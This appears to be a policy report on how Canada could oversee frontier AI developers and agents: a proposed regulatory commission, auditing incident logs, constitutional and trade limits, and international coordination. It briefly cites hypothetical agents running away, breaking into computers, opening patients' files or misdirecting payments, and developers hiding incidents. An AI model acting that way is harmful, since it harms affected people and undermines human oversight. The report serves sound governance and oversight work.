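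The proposed commission would have the powers that CAISI lacks. Bill C-34 would create it, and Bill C-36 would rename it and add privacy to its work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*. The Government of Canada (2026) describes it as an arm's-length body that could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Global News reports that Cabinet would appoint its five members. The Federal Court could enforce its orders, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*. The commission would therefore be more independent than the commissioner AIDA would have placed inside ISED.

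The commission's main drawbacks are delay and workload. If C-34 became law in June 2027, the commission might open around December 2028, and Parliament would still have to add frontier models and agents to the commission's mandate. The Privacy Commissioner would keep enforcing the existing privacy law during the transition, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. Geist (2026) already calls the commission overloaded in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*.

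The budget figures support him. In 2024 the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that the regulator in an earlier online harms bill would cost $201 million to operate over five years, and Canadian Heritage expected it to need 330 employees. The 2026 budget proposes 12 percent less for a commission that would also take over private-sector privacy, according to figures from Gowling WLG. The 2024 estimate works out to about $122,000 per full-time position per year. At that rate, the new commission's permanent budget of $29.3 million would pay for about 240 people, and probably fewer, because the 2024 average includes early years when the regulator would not have been fully staffed. The comparison is rough, since the earlier plan included a separate ombudsperson and staff could move over from the Privacy Commissioner's office.

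The Cyber Centre, part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), already helps organisations respond to intrusions, and CSE will also receive incident reports under the critical cyber systems law. But many agent failures fall outside the centre's expertise because an agent can fail, for example by paying the wrong supplier, without breaching anyone's security. CSE also collects foreign intelligence, so an American laboratory might hesitate to tell it about an unfixed weakness.

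ISED could set up a register quickly, but it would have the same conflict of interest as under AIDA, and the federal stake in Cohere makes that conflict worse.

Sector regulators have more influence than they are usually credited with. Schwab and colleagues found that all five financial-sector instruments they studied were soft law, meaning guidance that creates no statutory duty. They still classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect to be questioned about it. OSFI, the banking supervisor, could tell banks what to demand from suppliers of payments agents without waiting for Parliament. That would help a bank's customers, but the forty furniture wholesalers have no comparable supervisor.

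The best arrangement would divide the work but give companies a single point of contact. The Cyber Centre could take urgent reports at any hour, CAISI could analyse them, and the commission could inspect companies and impose penalties once it opens. Until then, the minister could ask the Federal Court for an emergency shutdown order. A 25-person AI unit inside the commission would cost roughly $3 million a year at the 2024 rate, or about a tenth of the permanent budget, though specialists in frontier models will command higher salaries than average.

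### Checking what developers file

A developer can understate a model's training compute or decide that an embarrassing incident was too minor to report. An inspector can check the compute figure against cloud bills and the records of the training run. To check the decision not to report, the inspector needs the company's log of unreported incidents and time to read some of the entries.

Sampling makes this manageable. Suppose a company has logged thousands of minor incidents and wrongly classified 5 percent of them. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of the mistakes is:

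1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

One mistake in the sample would justify a closer look. But sampling won't reveal incidents the company never logged, so an inspector should also compare the log with complaints from outsiders and the agents' activity records.

Illinois's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 315, will require audits, which California's SB 53 does not. An audit is more useful than a filing because someone outside the company examines the evidence, but its value depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine. Under a Canadian law, the company could pay for the audit while the regulator approved the auditor, set the questions and received the full report directly.

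OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere signed the November declaration in Paris, which commits them to comply with safety standards that national authorities "established or recognized", with independent third-party evaluation (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The commitment isn't legally binding, and Canada has not yet established such standards or named an authority to oversee them.

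A Canadian inspector has no right to enter a developer's office in San Francisco. The law should therefore make the developer responsible for delivering an audit report, wherever the auditor did the work. If an Illinois audit covered the same questions, Canada could accept a copy.

### What can Ottawa regulate?

Canada's constitution lists the subjects on which Parliament and the provinces can each make laws, and AI isn't on either list. The provinces control "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts, consumer protection and the regulation of most individual industries. A federal AI law would have to rest on a federal power, and three are plausible.

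The first is **trade and commerce**. In *General Motors v City National Leasing* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada set out five questions for a federal law that regulates trade in general:

- Is the measure part of a general regulatory scheme?
- Does an agency oversee the scheme?
- Does it concern trade as a whole, not one industry?
- Would the provinces be constitutionally unable to create it, even together?
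- Would it fail if one province stayed out?

The Court applied this boundary in two later decisions on securities regulation. In 2011 it rejected a national securities act because the act would have taken over the day-to-day regulation of an industry that the provinces already supervised. In 2018 it accepted a narrower federal draft aimed at risks to the whole financial system. A register of frontier models and a duty to report serious incidents look more like the 2018 draft, because a fault in one model can appear in every province on the same day. Rules on how a local employer uses a hiring tool look more like the 2011 act. The third question is still a problem, because a court could treat AI development as a single industry.

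The second option is **criminal law**, which lets Parliament prohibit something dangerous, set a penalty and make detailed rules around the prohibition. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld the licensing and registration of ordinary firearms on this basis, even though the provinces have jurisdiction over property. That ruling is a useful precedent for a register of AI agents and for a requirement that dangerous agents can be shut down. However, a model that drafts letters is less obviously dangerous than a rifle, so the government would need good evidence of danger.

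Parliament can also legislate for the **"peace, order and good government"** of Canada on matters of national concern. The Supreme Court upheld federal carbon pricing under this power in 2021, partly because one province's inaction could harm the others. One province's failure to control a runaway agent could do the same. But the Court applies this test strictly, and in 2023 it found much of the federal environmental assessment law unconstitutional for reaching too far into provincial matters. Ottawa would be safer relying mainly on the first two powers.

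The provinces also have strong claims to jurisdiction. Quebec already regulates automated decisions. In 2003 it asked its Court of Appeal whether the federal privacy law was constitutional, but the court never ruled. Ottawa eased that dispute by letting provincial privacy laws replace the federal one where they are substantially similar. It could do the same with duties on deployers, such as keeping a log of a consumer's purchases, but ten separate registers of frontier models would make little sense.

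Hospitals are mainly a provincial responsibility too. In the earlier example of an agent that opens patients' files on a health portal, a federal law could probably require the developer to report the incident. Requiring the provincial body that runs the portal to report it would be much riskier, so Ottawa would do better to negotiate an agreement for the provinces to pass on such reports.

### A company with no office in Canada

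Parliament can pass laws that apply outside Canada. When a statute doesn't specify where it applies, Canadian courts ask whether the activity has a "real and substantial connection" to the country. A company's activity can meet this test even if the company has no office in Canada.

In 2017 the Federal Court applied Canadian privacy law to Globe24h, a website run from Romania that republished Canadian court decisions and charged people to remove them quickly. The court did so because the content was Canadian, the site targeted Canadians, and the harm fell on people in Canada. In 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the provincial privacy commissioner's order against Clearview AI, a New York company that had collected photographs of British Columbians from the internet for facial recognition.

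A reporting law could therefore cover a foreign developer that sells a model to Canadians, or one whose agent breaks into a computer in Canada. The connection to Canada is weakest when a laboratory in California tests an unreleased prototype that harms nobody in Canada. Parliament could still try to cover the test by requiring developers to report internal incidents as a condition of serving Canadian customers. It should state this duty expressly in the statute, because a court would be unlikely to read it into general wording.

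A Canadian court order against a foreign developer may not be enforceable abroad. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, in *Google v Equustek*. A few months later, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. American courts also don't normally enforce another country's fines. If a developer has no money or staff in Canada, the federal government needs another way to make it comply.

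### What would make a developer comply?

Minister Evan Solomon says the new commission will be able to hold large technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines", according to BetaKit. A penalty of 3 percent of global revenue reaches $1 billion only for the few companies with revenue above about $33 billion a year.

A very large fine may still be a poor threat. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion worldwide, of which $800 million comes from Canada, and makes a profit of 25 percent on those Canadian sales:

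- maximum penalty = 3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion
- annual Canadian profit = 25% × $800 million = $200 million

The maximum penalty equals six years of Canadian profit, so a company that expected to pay it might leave the Canadian market. The threat works best when complying takes little work, because a developer has little reason to give up $200 million a year to avoid a one-page report. A smaller daily penalty for a missing report would be easier to impose and more believable.

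Restricting **market access** has the same limit. The government could order a company to stop serving Canadians until it filed its reports, but Canadian businesses would lose the service as well. In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under the Online News Act. Google threatened to do the same but negotiated a deal to pay $100 million a year. Registration would cost an AI company far less than the Online News Act stood to cost Meta or Google.

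**Government procurement** is quicker because Ottawa can write the three duties into its own contracts without a new statute. It could require suppliers of AI agents to report incidents within 72 hours and prove that they can shut the agents down. But developers can avoid these duties by not bidding. Governments can also misuse their buying power, as the United States has shown. Just Security reports that the US government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology when the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Canada's contract conditions should be public, relate to safety and apply to every bidder.

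**Public investment** gives Ottawa influence over fewer companies still. Solomon told BetaKit that the Cohere stake provides "a seat at the table", but he wouldn't disclose the commercial terms. The stake gives Ottawa no influence over a laboratory in San Francisco.

Regulating **data centres** is more promising. The 2026 budget lists more than 200 projects in the pipeline, and the government plans to help Canadian companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. It may buy capacity and resell it, or support the construction of data centres. In return, it could require operators to know who their large customers are, keep records of those customers' training runs, and have a tested way to cut off a customer. So far Ottawa has only asked data centre companies to follow voluntary guidelines, though Solomon says provinces can make rules with "more legislative teeth". None of these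 measures would affect a developer whose computers are outside Canada.

The most effective way to bind foreign developers may be through their Canadian customers. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) already expects banks to manage the risks of their outside suppliers, so it could ask banks to buy agents only from companies that promise to report incidents promptly. A foreign developer could ignore a letter from the federal government more easily than a condition set by Canada's banks together. If hospitals, telephone companies and federal departments put the same condition in their contracts, it would cover much of the Canadian market.

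### What the trade agreement forbids

The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), in force since July 2020, restricts how Canada can design the three kinds of rule but doesn't prohibit any of them. Under Article 19.16, a government may not require access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling the software. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

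| Requirement | Problem under CUSMA | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over source code before launch | Article 19.16 prohibits it | Ask for code only in a specific investigation |
| Store activity logs in Canada | Canada can't require local computing facilities as a condition of doing business | Require prompt access to logs stored anywhere |
| Open a Canadian office | Canada can't require one for cross-border services | Name a contact and someone to receive legal documents |
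| Register, report incidents and maintain a shutdown capability | No direct prohibition, but the rules must not discriminate | Apply the same threshold to Canadian and foreign developers |

It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code. There is a reasonable argument that they don't, because weights are numbers that come out of training, not code that programmers write. Canada can mostly avoid the question, since incident reports don't need to include the weights and CAISI can run many tests by sending a model questions over the internet.

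Discrimination is the more likely complaint. If Canada adopted California's threshold, the United States could argue that Canada chose the number to spare Cohere. Adopting the EU's lower threshold would weaken that argument. CUSMA has exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security, but a government that relies on them should expect to defend its evidence.

### Would Washington retaliate?

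A rule can comply with CUSMA and still provoke the United States. Canada's digital services tax is a precedent. In 2024, Parliament enacted a 3 percent tax on the revenue that large companies, most of them American, earned from Canadian users. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, 2025, three days before the first payments were due. On June 29, Ottawa announced that it would cancel the tax, although no tribunal had ruled that it broke the agreement.

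Like the tax, an AI reporting law would apply mainly to large American technology companies. But the tax was supposed to raise billions of dollars, while a registration form and an occasional incident report would cost each developer very little. Some of the companies also want rules, whereas the companies that paid the tax did not support it. On December 2, Carney acknowledged that the US administration takes a different position on international coordination but said OpenAI and Anthropic support it, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026).

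Canada could also say that it was only copying California and New York. That would persuade the companies more than it would the White House, which has set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In September, Trump told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Relations were already poor by then. Canada pulled out of trade talks in August, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Ottawa may therefore have less to lose from a new dispute, or Washington may be looking for one. Besides tariffs, Canada risks losing access to AI models. Washington's June order to Anthropic cut Canadians off from a leading model even though it involved no dispute with Canada.

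Ottawa can lower the risk of trade retaliation by adopting the rule together with other countries, keeping it short and avoiding any fee that looks like a tax. It should probably pay for the register from general revenue, even though New York charges the companies, because a tariff on Canadian steel or lumber would cost far more than a 25-person office.

### Should Canada regulate frontier developers at all?

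Anton Leicht advises countries without a frontier developer to concentrate on deployment, and Schwab and colleagues set out the broader case behind that advice. The EU's AI Act, the leading attempt to regulate developers, has been repeatedly delayed, and enforcing it against American laboratories is politically fragile. International agreements can't bind a US government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier technology rules spread abroad partly because few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer true. Countries without a frontier developer also bear AI's disruption while getting few of its gains.

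Canada's quick retreat on the digital services tax supports his reading of the politics. Stevenson and da Mota similarly argue in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies change their practices.

Schwab and colleagues reply that a country can close gaps in its own law before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from twenty jurisdictions. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, so most of what these governments want from AI companies is not legally required.

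That finding undercuts a government's claim that it must wait for a treaty. It doesn't fully answer Leicht, because the study records what the rules say, not whether companies obey them. A binding duty would improve Canada's entry in the dataset even if American developers ignored it. Binding law isn't always necessary, though. Japan has no hard law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Canada's experience with voluntary AI codes gives little reason to expect the same here.

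Which side is right depends on what Canada would ask developers to do. The study relays the argument, mentioned earlier, that a company can give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. It also relays the argument that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will tend to follow its safety measures everywhere, because those measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. If both arguments are right, Canadians will get much of the benefit of European safety measures without Canada passing a law, but they won't get the reports.

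Canada should therefore leave regulating the design of frontier models mostly to larger jurisdictions and use its own laws to require information from developers. Leicht's advice is right for expensive duties, such as changing how a laboratory trains its models. It is less convincing for a duty to send Ottawa a short document that the company has probably already written for someone else. Canada can impose heavier duties on deployers within its borders, such as keeping logs and practising shutdowns, because its courts and regulators can enforce them.

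### Accepting filings from Europe and California

Stevenson and da Mota want Canada to connect other countries' rules instead of writing a rival set. They suggest shared templates, joint testing programmes and mutual recognition, in which an assessment done in one country counts in another. They note that more than 98 percent of Canadian technology firms are small or very small, and that few can afford staff to deal with several regulators.

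This is a strong argument against another AIDA, but a compute threshold would already exempt nearly all of those firms. Recognition would instead be useful because it makes it hard for a large foreign developer to complain about the burden.

A developer that notifies the EU about a model could send Canada a copy at the same time, with an added page naming its Canadian contact, the main Canadian products that use the model, and the person who can stop the model. A developer that reports an incident to California or New York could also send Canada a copy at the same time and state whether anyone in Canada was affected.

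Canada should accept paperwork prepared for foreign regulators but decide for itself which incidents must be reported. California didn't consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. If Canada had deferred to that decision, its rules would have had the same gap as California's law. An incident that met the Canadian definition would have to be reported in Canada, even if no other government had asked for a report.

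Foreign filings might also disappear if the EU weakens its rules or the US federal government succeeds in overturning state laws. The Canadian statute should therefore impose its own complete reporting duty and accept a foreign filing as one way to meet it. Canadian officials would then still receive the reports if California's law were overturned.

Full mutual recognition would also require other governments to accept Canadian documents, but Canada has none to offer yet. The UK is the most likely first partner. In October the two countries agreed to work on compatible security standards that would make recognition possible, and to consider staff exchanges and coordinated testing, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

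### The technology stability board

Carney has proposed an international body for AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The AI body does not exist as of December 2026. Solomon said in September that it would evaluate models before their release. But November's budget said only that Canada would explore a new body, "potentially" a technology stability board, to develop shared standards, assess advanced models and coordinate responses to risks, according to Gowling WLG. Solomon had not confirmed the board as of early December.

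The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, is a modest model for an AI board. It can't compel banks or governments. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which apply its recommendations using their own powers. In October it published 12 recommended practices for financial institutions using AI and withdrew July guidance that had told them to treat AI as "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An AI board could correct its advice just as quickly, but its recommendations would have no force in Canada unless a Canadian regulator could act on them.

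Supporters can point out that governments have created such bodies quickly before. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, written by a former OECD official, cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which governments created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The best reason for doubt, from the same article, is that an international agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States.

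The United States and China matter even more because they host nearly all frontier developers. Many analysts think a global standards body would have little effect without both, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Carney raised AI with President Xi Jinping on November 17. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian summary gave no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

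Without the two powers, a board's members could still agree on one incident form, share test results and warn each other about a fault in a widely used model. They could also ask developers for early access, and some would probably agree. But they couldn't make an American laboratory submit an unreleased model for testing, which is the part of the plan Solomon emphasised.

Canada therefore has no good reason to delay its own law until the board exists. Carney said on December 2 that the next six months, which end in early June 2027, would be essential to determining whether the leading AI powers can agree on safety measures. If they don't agree, Canada can still exchange reports with Britain, because the October partnership provides for sharing sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But Canada will have few reports to exchange until Parliament makes reporting mandatory.
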